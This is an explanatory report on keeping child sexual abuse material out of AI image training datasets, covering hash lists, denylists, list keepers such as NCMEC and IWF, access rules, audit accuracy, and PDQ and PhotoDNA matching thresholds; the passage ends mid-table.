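# Hash lists and denylists for keeping child abuse material out of AI training datasets

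## Training datasets, hashes and denylists explained

Image generators and other AI models that connect pictures with words learn from very large collections of captioned images, most of which developers take from the open web. A program that copies web content in bulk can also pick up child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images, video or other content showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, hundreds of CSAM images were in LAION-5B, a public dataset of several billion images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other generators.

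Developers have two main tools for keeping child abuse material out of training datasets. A hash list is a collection of digital fingerprints of abuse images that a hotline, charity, company or police body has identified. The developer compares the fingerprint of every file in the dataset with the list. A denylist is a list of web addresses, domains or words, and the developer leaves out any item that matches an entry. Online platforms used both tools before dataset builders did. A platform can check each file as a user uploads it, whereas a dataset builder has billions of items to check at once and may not hold the files.

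### From crawl to dataset

Most public image datasets start from an existing web crawl, usually by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. The August 2026 snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content, by Common Crawl's own count. Dataset builders need only the tags that place images on a page. Each tag gives the address of an image, and many also carry alt-text, a short description for people who cannot see the image. The address and description together make one image-text pair. *DataComp* (2023) describes extracting these pairs from Common Crawl's files from 2014 to November 2022, which yielded 88 billion pairs after duplicates were removed. The duplicate check compared addresses and text but not the images themselves, so an image found at two addresses stayed in the pool twice.

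Filtering comes next, and it removes most of the pool. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 300 small machines in parallel to download the images. The team threw out very short texts and very small files, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, to discard poorly matched pairs. The CLIP step removed around 90% of some 50 billion images, leaving just under 6 billion. It checks whether the text matches the image, not whether the image is legal. The team also used CLIP in a separate step to try to filter out illegal content, and they tagged pornographic images without deleting them. They warned that automated filters were "far from perfect" and that harmful images were likely to pass.

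The last step is releasing the dataset. Each row of LAION-5B holds an image's URL, caption, height and width, and a few scores, but not the image itself.

### Links and stored files

LAION-5B is therefore a link dataset. It holds web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains that maintainers publish links because of storage costs, privacy concerns or copyright. The images behind LAION-5B would take up several hundred terabytes. Other builders publish the image files. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of about 100 million images, stored as 12.9 terabytes of files on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. Its builders chose files partly because links stop working.

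*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports an attempt to download the images behind DataComp's links. Of the 371.8 million links tried by 3 April 2026, 76.1% still returned a file. A screener who downloaded the dataset then would have missed nearly a quarter of those images, and earlier users may still have copies of some of them.

Links that still work may return something else. Carlini's team compared LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of about 400 million pairs released in 2021, with downloads they made in April and August 2022. They found 175 million changed images in April and 183 million in August. Their strict test probably counted many pictures that a website had only resized or recompressed, and none of the changed domains they sampled looked malicious. Still, a clean scan of a link dataset covers only the files downloaded that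 day, and a user who downloads a year later gets a somewhat different set.

When a maintainer deletes a bad link from a dataset, copies that people have already downloaded and smaller datasets drawn from it do not change. Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets they monitored over six months, and noticed that people rarely download the billion-image datasets whole and more often draw smaller datasets from them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of DataComp's image pool, describes the same problem with personal data, and adds that models trained on an earlier version may retain what they learned from the deleted images. Stanford Internet Observatory also says open datasets are hard to clean because no central body hosts the data.

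Stored hashes solve part of the problem. In early 2023, LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, computed a hash of each image to guard against tampering. When it cleaned the dataset a year later, it could compare those hashes with lists from child protection organisations without opening any links (LAION, 2024). Later users can also use the hashes to reject any download that differs from the file LAION checked. This also rejects some harmless images, because an image's hash changes if a website resizes it. People who still have the old dataset can delete every row that is missing from the cleaned version.

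When a dataset contains stored files, every user has the same bytes, so one thorough scan covers every copy of that release. But if the scan misses an abuse image, the host and everyone who downloads the dataset possess it. GPIC's release also omits the image addresses, so only someone who has the original addresses can check it directly against a list of blocked addresses.

### Known material, and why developers do not look

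Older laws and news reports often use the phrase "child pornography". *Overview Terminology Guidelines 2025* (2025), from ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, advises against the phrase because such material is itself a form of abuse.

Screening depends on a narrower category, known material, which is CSAM that an authorised body has already classified and fingerprinted. A hash list treats all other CSAM as new, including old images that nobody has ever reported. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, treats detecting known content and identifying new content as separate problems, and offers hashing as a solution to the first.

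In most countries, a developer cannot legally open an image to settle a doubtful case, because possessing the file is an offence and wanting to clean a dataset does not generally excuse it. Viewing the image also harms the employee who has to look and the child, whose abuse another stranger has now seen. The Stanford researchers reported their matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States without viewing the images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could. Hashes make this division of labour possible because they let a developer learn that a file matches known material without any of its staff seeing the picture.

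### Two kinds of hash

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same program always gives the same hash for the same file.

Cryptographic hash functions, such as MD5 and SHA-1, are designed so that even the smallest change to a file produces a completely different hash. This is called the avalanche effect. If two hashes differ, comparing them therefore doesn't show how similar the files are. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) defines a cryptographic match as one where the two hashes are identical, which in practice means that the files are exact copies.

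Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, stay similar when an image changes slightly. Ofcom describes a simplified method that turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others. The result is a string of 25 digits. The distance between two pictures is the number of places where their strings differ, and the pictures match if that distance is no larger than a preset threshold.

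A photograph of a mountain lake, with a bright sky, dark slopes and a patch of light on the water, might have the perceptual string 11111 11011 10001 00100 00000. An exact copy has the same string and the same cryptographic hash. If somebody re-saves the photograph at a smaller size, it looks the same, but the bytes of the file are different, so the new cryptographic hash bears no relation to the old one. In the perceptual string, one square near the average might flip, giving 11111 11011 10011 00100 00000, at a distance of 1 from the original. A second visitor's photograph of the same lake from the other shore might give 11111 01111 00110 00000 01100, at a distance of 9. With any threshold between those two distances, the re-saved picture counts as a match and the second visitor's does not.

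| Compared with the original photograph | Cryptographic hash | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Match | Match |
| Same photograph, re-saved | No match | Match |
| Different photograph of the same lake | No match | No match |

Real hash functions use longer hashes and subtler measurements than this. They still miss some matches and produce some false ones, at rates that depend on the function and the threshold. Newcomers tend to misunderstand the bottom row of the table. A hash describes a picture as a whole and does not identify anything in it, whether a lake, a face or a crime. In Ofcom's example, two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may. A second photograph from an incident already on a hash list will therefore normally go undetected until someone has hashed that photograph too. A harmless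 image can also occasionally have a hash close to a listed one, which causes a false positive, where a tool flags an item that is not CSAM.

Perceptual hashing is a well-tested way to detect copies. *Separating fact from fiction*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that runs a hotline and keeps a hash list, points out that the technique has existed for decades and that PhotoDNA's makers built it to stop known abuse images from recirculating.

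### A file, a place, a kind of content

Hash lists, denylists and classifiers identify different things. A hash list identifies a particular file, or a particular picture if the hashes are perceptual, wherever it appears on the web.

A denylist matches web addresses or words, regardless of what the image shows. Under Ofcom's June 2026 draft code of practice for online services, a link matches if it is on a list of CSAM addresses or contains a listed domain. This kind of blocking can remove an image that nobody has hashed, as long as it is at a listed address. It misses copies of the same image at unlisted addresses, which matters because images recur in large datasets such as DataComp's 88 billion image-text pairs. It can also remove harmless images that share a page or domain with illegal ones.

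A classifier is a model that estimates from an item's content whether it belongs to a category. It can assess items that nobody has seen before, but its estimates are uncertain. *DataComp* reports a comparison on 40,000 random images from Common Crawl, in which one classifier for sexual content flagged between 7.2% and 14.4% of the images, depending on how strictly the researchers set it, while Google's commercial service flagged 3.5%. Both tools detect adult content in general, so the images they flag are usually legal, and they may miss abuse images that don't look pornographic.

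Current datasets often combine all of these techniques, and the names can mislead. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes cutting 2.9 billion image-text pairs down to 103.8 million. The team used a domain blocklist to exclude stock-photo agencies and similar sources, and perceptual hashes to find duplicates within the collection. They also removed 1.19 million images that at least one of three classifiers had flagged as sexual content. The step that draws on lists of known CSAM applied only to images from LAION, which the team kept only if they also appear in LAION's cleaned release. Hundreds of millions of pairs came from other sources, and the paper's main account of its safety filtering mentions no comparison of those with a hash list. A reader who saw only "perceptual hashing" and "domain blocklist" in a summary of the dataset could easily conclude that all of it had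 been checked for CSAM.

### Precision, recall and prevalence

Precision and recall measure how well any of these tools works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are CSAM, and recall is the share of the CSAM in the dataset that the tool flags. Prevalence is the share of all items in the dataset that are CSAM, so it doesn't depend on the tool.

Prevalence strongly affects precision. If a dataset of one billion images contains 1,000 that are CSAM, a tool that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags one harmless image in a million has a recall of 80%. It also produces about 1,000 false positives, so its precision is only 44%. If the same tool scans 1,000 files that a hotline has received, half of them CSAM, it will flag about 400, almost certainly without a mistake. If *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, then precision is *rp* / (*rp*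 + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, as it is in a web-scale dataset, false positives can outnumber true matches even if *f* is very small.

Recall is harder to establish because it requires knowing how much the tool missed, and nobody knows that for a dataset scraped from the web. Developers can publish the number of matches, but a low number on its own could equally mean that the dataset is clean or that the list is poor.

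### The order of the task

Screening starts with obtaining the lists, which takes time because the organisations that keep them share them only under contract. The developer then matches the dataset's hashes against the hash lists and blocks items whose address or text is on a denylist. If the dataset consists of links, it makes sense to block addresses before downloading anything, so that the blocked files never reach the developer's disks. The developer needs to handle matches under rules settled beforehand, without anyone opening the files out of curiosity. The next step is to search for material the lists missed. Classifiers are useful for this because new material has no listed hash to match.

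The final step is to record which lists were used and their dates, the kind of hash, the number of matches and what happened to them. In its draft amendments on intimate images shared on online services, Ofcom asks providers to keep a written record of how they balanced precision and recall, and to review that balance at least every six months. The amendments do not cover training datasets, but a dataset builder could keep the same kind of record.

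## Who makes the lists and who can get them

Three child protection organisations keep the hash lists that a dataset builder is most likely to use: NCMEC in the United States, IWF in the United Kingdom and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). They find images in different ways and apply different rules about what to list. Microsoft and a few others run services that match files against these lists, each with its own conditions.

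### The list keepers

NCMEC learns of most images from companies. When online services become aware of suspected CSAM, American law requires them to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images that year, of which 13.9 million were unique. Over 20 years, images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times. Hash lists are useful because offenders share the same files so often.

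IWF began hashing images in 2015. The images come from public reports, its analysts' own searches, and the Child Abuse Image Database, where British police forces store material from their investigations. The police images need to be reassessed. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes assessing more than 600,000 images and videos from the database in 2025. For a significant proportion, the assessors found that the material was not criminal or could not be certain that it showed a child.

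C3P relies more on automation. In 2017 it launched Project Arachnid, a system that searches the web for images matching known material and sends removal notices to the companies hosting them. By 1 July 2026 Arachnid had processed more than 176 billion images and flagged more than 126 million suspect images and videos for human review. The reviewers are 76 analysts at 18 hotlines and child protection organisations in 17 countries.

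### How an image gets onto a list

When a member of the public reports a web page to IWF, an analyst opens it and decides whether anything on it is criminal under British law. An assessor then views each criminal image, records the age and sex of each child, and grades the severity of the abuse using three categories from British sentencing guidelines. IWF's software then automatically creates PhotoDNA, MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 hashes of the image. A separate quality team, which answers to a different director from the rest of the hotline, checks assessments for accuracy and consistency. Members receive new data twice a day, according to IWF's *Our Datasets & Services*. The police database also receives the hashes.

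NCMEC would more likely receive the image in a company's report. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list for companies.

Organisations differ in how many reviews they require. For *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) interviewed staff at five organisations that manage hash databases, including IWF, C3P and Interpol. NCMEC did not respond to an invitation. The paper labels the organisations A to E to keep their procedures confidential. Two require three matching votes. Another varies the number of reviews with the difficulty of the image, and always requires several for older teenagers. One dropped from three reviewers to two after an internal evaluation found that the third added little. The fifth sets no procedure. Its members add hashes directly if the content meets agreed criteria, and other members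 can dispute them.

A third review requires another person to look at the image, which leaves them less time for new ones. Everyone Rottier's team interviewed mentioned the psychological strain. Slower reviewing also means a shorter list for dataset builders.

### Corrections and withdrawals

Charities and companies exchange hashes through platforms that NCMEC runs. Thorn, an American charity that develops child protection technology, led the creation of the first platform in 2012 so that companies could share hashes with each other. That platform moved to NCMEC in 2014, and NCMEC then added a second one for hashes from non-governmental organisations.

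On these platforms, every entry belongs to the organisation that submitted it. According to NCMEC's technical manual, only the submitter can change or retract an entry. Another member who thinks an entry is wrong can vote against it and choose a reason from a fixed set, but the entry stays until the submitter acts. After a retraction, the platform shows a dated notice so that other members can delete their copies. A builder who downloads the list once and never updates it will keep matching against withdrawn entries.

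By default, everyone on the platform can see a member's entries, but the member can restrict access to named members. Two users may therefore receive different lists on the same day, so "we used NCMEC's hashes" does not fully describe a scan.

### Different laws, different lists

The lists also differ because NCMEC applies the definition in American federal law, while IWF applies British law, which also prohibits some drawings, cartoons and computer-generated images of child abuse. IWF's list contained 8,988 such items at the end of 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*. A drawing that belongs on IWF's list can be an error on NCMEC's. When Concentrix (2024), a company that moderates content for other businesses, audited NCMEC's list, it found five cartoon or anime items that fell outside the federal definition, and NCMEC removed them.

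The narrowest common standard is Interpol's Baseline. It covers real children who appear to be under 13, in images that show sexual activity or focus on the child's genital or anal area. According to IWF, material that meets this standard is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. One organisation in the study by Rottier and colleagues lists only severe abuse of real children under 13. Its database has fewer than 500,000 entries, while each of the other four has at least two million. IWF lists everything that is criminal in Britain and labels each entry in enough detail for use under the laws of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or under the Baseline.

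Older teenagers are the hardest group for all the list makers to classify. IWF must be certain that a person is under 18 before it asks a website to remove an image, and it often cannot be certain from appearance alone when the person is 16 or 17. In those cases, its assessors depend on police records of identified victims. Images of teenagers whom the police have not identified are therefore less likely to be on the list, although IWF finds that sexual images of this age group circulate widely. Dataset builders can expect lower recall for images of older teenagers.

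Some organisations have begun to list images that fall short of the legal definition of child abuse material. NCMEC keeps a separate "exploitative" list for images of identified victims that may not be illegal, such as a suggestive photograph of a child whose abuse appears in other pictures. C3P's matching tool also covers what C3P calls "harmful-abusive" images. IWF introduced an exploitative category in October 2025 and added more than 72,000 images to it in just over two months. It has used the category only internally so far, but intends to share it with companies. NCMEC's manual also lists separate collections for AI-generated material.

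The broader lists suit training data well. Deleting a lawful photograph from a platform may wrong the person who posted it, but leaving it out of a dataset of billions of images barely affects the dataset and keeps the child's picture out of the model. A match with an exploitative list does not show that a file is illegal, so the dataset builder should keep those matches separate from CSAM matches, which the builder may have a duty to report.

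### How large the lists are

List keepers count different things, and the published figures are easy to misread.

| List | What the figure counts | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC, shared with companies | Hashes | More than 12.1 million | 31 December 2025 |
| NCMEC, as audited by Concentrix | Unique images and videos | 538,922 | Late 2023 |
| IWF Hash List | Hashes of images and videos | 3,224,085 | End of 2025 |
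| IWF URL List | Web addresses on an average day | 6,923 | 2025 |
| IWF list of addresses with non-photographic imagery | Web addresses | 465 | End of 2025 |

IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* reports that 260,699 different addresses appeared on the URL List during 2025. The list is much shorter on any single day because IWF checks it daily and removes an address once the material has gone. Project Arachnid's published totals count images processed and notices sent, not the hashes C3P holds.

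Adding the figures together would count many images twice. *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*, an entry in the children's charity Childhood's directory of tools, describes the platform for non-governmental organisations as a pool of hashes from NCMEC, IWF and C3P. IWF made all its PhotoDNA hashes available there under an agreement it announced in *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. A builder who matches against both IWF's list and NCMEC's platform is probably repeating much of the work.

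The two NCMEC figures are harder to reconcile. NCMEC shared 12.1 million hashes in 2025, more than 20 times the number of files in the audit two years earlier. The list may have grown, one file can have several hashes, and the later figure may include other organisations' entries. NCMEC does not explain how much of the difference each accounts for.

Even 12.1 million is far fewer than the 77.1 million files NCMEC had labelled by the end of 2025. Its labels describe several kinds of content, so many of those files may not be CSAM, and others may not have had their three reviews. But NCMEC's analysts have evidently seen some files that are not on the list companies receive.

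For an image dataset, a list's mix of images and videos matters as well as its total size. About 60% of the files in the audit were videos, whereas IWF's list has 3,049,074 images and 175,011 videos. Companies also hash videos in incompatible formats. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* reports that an industry project begun in 2022 with NCMEC, Meta and Google has helped to hash and detect more than 750,000 abuse videos.

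### Receiving hashes or sending files

Some list keepers give approved users the hashes themselves. This suits large datasets because the builder can check billions of files on its own machines instead of sending them elsewhere.

NCMEC shares its hashes for free with online services and other industry partners, which have to ask it for a login. At the end of 2025, 78 companies were receiving them. More than 2,000 had registered to report to NCMEC, so most of those were not using its list. IWF provides its list to fee-paying members, who can download the hashes or match against them through Microsoft's cloud service. More than 200 members used IWF's services in 2025, and 54 of them subscribed to the hash lists.

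IWF also lets makers of safety technology compute their own kinds of hash from its images inside a secure environment. This helps if a matching tool uses a hash format that IWF doesn't supply, and the company never has to hold the images.

With other services, the user submits files and learns whether they match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA Cloud Service is the best documented. Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ* explains that the service accepts images but not video, converts them into hashes immediately and does not store them. Microsoft intends it for trusted online service providers and businesses that host their users' content, and an outside company vets each applicant. Customers should not submit images that they know to be illegal, so Microsoft offers a test system with harmless pictures that produce simulated matches. A dataset builder can use the test system to check that its software handles a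 match properly before the real scan.

Under Microsoft's *PhotoDNA Cloud Service Terms of Use* (2018), customers may use the service only to prevent the spread of child abuse material and to support investigations into it. Microsoft may audit their use, and it sends NCMEC each customer's name and number of matches. Microsoft grants access at its sole discretion and can suspend a customer at any time. The free version has a monthly transaction limit, which a dataset with billions of images would almost certainly exceed, and heavy users must use a paid product.

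C3P offers a free matching tool, Shield by Project Arachnid, which compares media on a company's service with C3P's hashes. According to a directory of automated web visitors kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, Shield fetches a file at the request of the domain's owner and scans it. This suits a website operator, but a dataset builder does not own the domains in its crawl and would have to discuss another arrangement with C3P.

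IWF's *Image Intercept* is a matching tool for small businesses that uses the full IWF Hash List. IWF presents it as a way to reach organisations beyond its membership. Thorn sells Safer, which combines hash matching with a classifier, to companies that host content.

### Can researchers and open-source projects qualify?

Dataset builders can get the lists, but only by individual agreement. LAION, a small non-profit, obtained lists from child protection organisations to clean up LAION-5B. However, the standard conditions are written for applicants that run an online service. A university group that has downloaded a web crawl does not host other people's uploads, so it may have trouble filling in the application.

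Dataset builders may qualify for PhotoDNA, since Microsoft's *Organizations, Businesses & Non-Profits* lists technology companies, developers and non-profit organisations among those that can. Removing abuse images before publishing a dataset also fits the contract's stated purpose. However, the clause on internal use would let an open-source project scan only its own dataset, not offer scanning to other builders as a service through its account.

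People without an institution are in an even weaker position. Even the short form for Shield, Project Arachnid's *Request an account*, has fields for an organisation, a job title and a legal jurisdiction, and a volunteer collective may have none of these.

A dataset builder who is denied access to a list can compute hashes of the dataset and ask a list keeper, or a partner that already has access, to run the comparison. They can do this without receiving the images or showing the builder the list. Someone has to agree to do it, so it makes sense to ask before collecting the data. A builder who waits until release may already possess illegal files and have no way to find them.

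### How accurate the entries are

The main public evidence on accuracy is Concentrix's audit of NCMEC's list, which it described as the first audit of any CSAM hash list. NCMEC commissioned it partly to encourage more companies to use the list. Between 16 October and 8 December 2023, nine moderators examined all 538,922 images and videos on the list, each of which received two independent reviews. They agreed that 99.99% met the US federal definition of CSAM.

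The moderators questioned 59 files, about one in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the definition, and five were cartoons. Two were videos too damaged to play, and in the last two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days.

The audit covered the whole list at the time, so it has no sampling error, but it was less independent than it could have been. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), the moderators used NCMEC's review system and protocols at an NCMEC office, and Concentrix donated the work, worth $300,000. The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already judged every file to be CSAM, since their task was to agree or disagree with that judgment.

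That knowledge may have affected the result. Rottier and colleagues had reviewers from the Dutch National Police classify 2,031 images and videos in two rounds. The reviewers agreed on 89.4% of files when they could not see earlier votes and on 97.1% when they could. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.67 to 0.89. The rounds used different files, so seeing the votes may not account for the whole increase, but some reviewers probably follow their colleagues.

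The police test does not show that a tenth of listed images are errors, because it included many files that had been through only one review, and the officer who chose them wanted a range of ages and severity. NCMEC's list contained only files that had passed at least three reviews, which tends to leave the clear cases. The police reviewers disagreed mostly about age, about whether a pose was sexual, and about images that looked harmless alone but came from a known abuse series. When they were unsure about age, they tended not to classify a file as CSAM. Disputed images like these often never reach a list, so careful reviewing makes the entries more accurate but the list less complete.

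I would therefore trust a listed entry, at least on the list that Concentrix audited. Nobody has published a comparable check of the 12.1 million hashes that NCMEC now shares. The audit also did not test matching, which can produce false positives even when every entry is correct. For training data, it matters more how much known abuse material the list leaves out, which the audit was not designed to measure.

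### The case for secrecy

List keepers have good reasons not to publish their lists. A public list of web addresses would be a directory of child abuse material. Hashes reveal much less, but an offender with a public hash list could check which images the authorities already knew about. Restricting access also lets list keepers cut off anyone who misuses the data.

One objection to hash lists is that outsiders cannot tell what the entries are. A hash of a political cartoon looks like a hash of an abuse image, and even approved users with the whole list see only strings of characters. Rottier and colleagues warn that a single wrong entry can spread to every provider that uses the list. An entry added by mistake or for another purpose could remain for years if it rarely matched anything.

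Wrong entries are a more serious problem for platforms than for dataset builders. On a platform, a wrong entry can lead to a report about a named user. In a scraped dataset, it usually just removes one harmless image, although a report about that image would still waste investigators' time. For builders, the bigger problem is that secrecy makes a list's coverage hard to judge. A builder choosing between two lists cannot compare their contents and has to rely on totals that count different things.

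List keepers can publish how well their lists perform while keeping the entries secret. Concentrix inspected every file in private and published the result, and other list keepers could commission the same kind of audit. NCMEC's platform already records retractions and votes against entries. Publishing yearly totals of both, and the number of entries each organisation contributes, would help outsiders judge the lists without exposing any hashes.

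## Matching a dataset: the kind of hash and the threshold

Once a builder has access to a list, screening is a simple comparison repeated across a very large dataset. The builder must choose which kind of hash to use and, if it is perceptual, how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. These choices affect how much known material the scan finds and how many harmless pictures it flags.

### From file to match

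A program can compute a cryptographic hash from the bytes of a file alone, but for a perceptual hash it has to open the file as a picture and work from the pixels, so it cannot hash a file too damaged to display. The dataset and the list must use the same hash function, because nobody can compare a PDQ hash with a PhotoDNA hash or convert one into the other. Ofcom says that an organisation that wanted to change its list's hash function would probably have to start the list again, unless it had kept the original images.

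With cryptographic hashes, the program checks whether the file's hash is on the list, and the comparison is over. With perceptual hashes, it measures a distance. PDQ produces a string of 256 bits, and the usual measure is the number of differing positions, called the Hamming distance. Here is an invented example with only 16 bits:

| | Hash | Hamming distance from the file |
|---|---|---|
| File in the dataset | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | |
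| List entry A | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 |
| List entry B | 0010 1011 0110 1100 | 7 |

Entry A differs from the file only at the sixth position. Entry B differs at seven positions, about as many as two strings of coin tosses would, since they disagree half the time on average. With a threshold of 2, the file would match A but not B, and one match is enough to flag it.

As Steinebach (2024) explains in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, a PhotoDNA hash consists of 144 numbers between 0 and 255 that describe how sharply the brightness changes in different parts of the picture. Matching compares these numbers rather than individual bits, most commonly by Euclidean distance. To calculate it, a program subtracts each number in one hash from its counterpart in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. It then applies a threshold to the result.

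A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but it also flags more unrelated pictures whose hashes happen to be similar. No threshold eliminates both missed copies and false matches.

### Cost, recall and false positives

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry timed both kinds of hash on a laptop for the Australian Federal Police (*PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, 2019). 90% of MD5 hashes finished within 0.02 seconds, and most PDQ hashes within about 0.08 seconds. At 0.08 seconds each, five billion files would take one processor almost 13 years, but a thousand processors would need less than five days, which is probably affordable for anyone who can pay to download a dataset of that size.

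Searching for perceptual matches is slower than searching for exact ones. An exact search is fast because it can discard almost every entry immediately. Dalins and colleagues calculate that checking the first eight bits of an MD5 hash rules out 99.6% of other hashes. A perceptual search cannot discard an entry just because one bit differs. Comparing five billion files with each of the roughly three million image hashes on IWF's list would take 15 quadrillion distance measurements.

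An index lets the program skip most comparisons. Suppose the program cuts each 16-bit hash in the example into four groups of four bits. Two hashes within a distance of 2 can differ in at most two groups, so at least two groups must be identical. The program therefore only has to compare the file with entries that share a group with it. It checks entry A, which shares three groups, and skips entry B, which shares none. Dalins and colleagues used this method, called multi-index hashing, and cut search times by about a third. The saving grew with the size of the collection.

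Exact matching has almost no accidental false positives. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so even 15 quadrillion comparisons would be extremely unlikely to produce one chance match. If an exact match turns out to be harmless, the list probably has a wrong entry or the builder's software has a fault. However, exact matching misses every resized or recompressed version of a listed file, which reduces recall.

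Perceptual matching finds many of those versions but also produces some false positives. It is the only option when the builder no longer has the original bytes, for example because the download software shrank every picture before saving it. Builders can use both methods if they compute cryptographic hashes as the files arrive and perceptual hashes afterwards.

Exact matching is the only option when the builder has cryptographic hashes but no pictures, as LAION did when it cleaned up LAION-5B, when a list entry has no perceptual hash, or when the builder cannot get a licence for the perceptual hash function the list uses. PDQ is open source, but it is not among IWF's standard hashes. A builder who can compute only PDQ and cryptographic hashes would have to use exact matching against IWF's list or find PDQ hashes elsewhere.

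When exact and perceptual matching are both possible, it makes sense to run both. The exact search takes little compute, and its matches need less checking. Removing the matched files first also leaves fewer for the slower perceptual search.

### Why longer lists produce more chance matches

A false-positive rate can be per comparison, meaning the chance that one harmless file matches one unrelated list entry, or per file, meaning the chance that a harmless file matches anything on the list. A dataset builder needs the per-file rate, which is much higher because every file is compared with every entry.

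If *c* is the false-positive rate per comparison and the list has *L* entries, the rate per file is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*L*. When *c* is tiny, this is very close to *c* × *L*. Suppose *c* is one in a trillion. With a million entries on the list, one harmless file in a million will match something by chance. With ten million entries, one in 100,000 will. In a dataset of five billion files, the longer list would raise the number of false positives from 5,000 to 50,000, even with the same hash function and threshold.

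Some list entries are more likely than others to produce false matches, which the formula doesn't take into account. Pictures with large areas of plain colour have less detail for a hash to describe, so their hashes are more likely to match. PDQ therefore calculates a quality score with each hash, which Ofcom describes as a way to flag such pictures. The score is useful for web data, which contains many logos, banners and blank placeholders. If one list entry matches thousands of different files, the builder should suspect that its hash comes from a picture with little detail, although a widely copied image could also produce that many matches.

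Two overlapping lists add fewer chance matches than their combined length suggests, because two hashes of the same picture tend to produce the same false positives. A longer list finds more abuse material but also produces more false positives, so Steinebach says larger databases may need a stricter threshold. With a stricter threshold, some recall is lost for every image on the list, including those that were there before it grew.

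### Tests of PDQ

Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten Australian investigations that police had reviewed and classified as child exploitation material. They altered each image and measured how much its hash changed. When they converted the images to another file format, almost 95% of the hashes stayed the same, and 99.96% of the images still matched at the threshold PDQ's makers recommend, leaving about 90 misses. Nearly all moderately reduced copies also matched, but fewer images matched after larger changes to the picture.

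This is strong evidence about ordinary copies because the researchers used real abuse material, which few people can legally do. But they made the copies themselves, and nobody knows what mix of changes the copies on the web have been through, so 99.96% is not an estimate of recall for a scraped dataset. They also did not measure a false-positive rate.

In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) looked at unrelated pictures as well as copies. They compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random, making about 50 million pairs. The PDQ hashes of two photographs differed on average in exactly half of their bits, with a standard deviation of 3.21%. If each bit were set by an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 3.13%, so PDQ performs almost as well on random photographs as a hash of its length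 can.

They also altered 250,000 of the photographs. Heavy compression changed less than 1% of the hash bits on average, and enlarging a picture by half changed 2.4%. Most copies were therefore very close to their originals, while unrelated pictures were far away, so a threshold can separate the two groups. But at least one compressed photograph was almost as far from its original as an unrelated picture would be.

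The hashes were close but seldom identical. Only 23% of the compressed photographs and 1.6% of the enlarged ones kept the same PDQ hash. A builder who searched an ordinary database of perceptual hashes for identical values would miss most of these altered copies, which perceptual hashing is meant to catch, and would get no error message.

Fifty million pairs are also too few to show how PDQ would perform on a web-sized dataset, because scanning five billion files against three million entries involves 300 million times as many comparisons. Abuse images are not a random sample of photographs, either. Dalins and colleagues found that some positions in the PDQ hash were 1 more often than others, particularly among the abuse images, and they suggest that pictures of one type tend to share a composition. Pictures with similar compositions have more similar hashes, so chance matches should be more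 common between them than between random photographs from Flickr.

### Tests of PhotoDNA

McKeown and Buchanan left PhotoDNA out because access to it is restricted. Independent tests of it are rare, but Steinebach, at the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, ran two. In the first, he compared 2,000 photographs of one group of people with one another. The poses were similar, which should make the photographs difficult to tell apart. In the second, he compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with a varied collection of 160,000.

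At the settings he considers a good compromise, neither test produced a false match, and about 99% of recompressed or resized copies still matched. At a looser setting, 0.3% of the 2,000 similar photographs had a false match. This rate is per image, so it would be higher in a larger collection. In the second test, the closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph, which is a correct match. The next closest pairs came from series of photographs taken moments apart.

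*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports the largest and least favourable test. They computed PhotoDNA hashes for 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, without altering any to force a match, and compared every pair, about 20.5 billion in all. One pair of clearly different photographs matched at the stricter of two thresholds from earlier research, and 32 pairs matched at the looser one.

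They report these results per image, as 0.001% and 0.03%. The same results look very different per comparison:

| Test of PhotoDNA | Comparisons | False matches | Share of images affected | Rate per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
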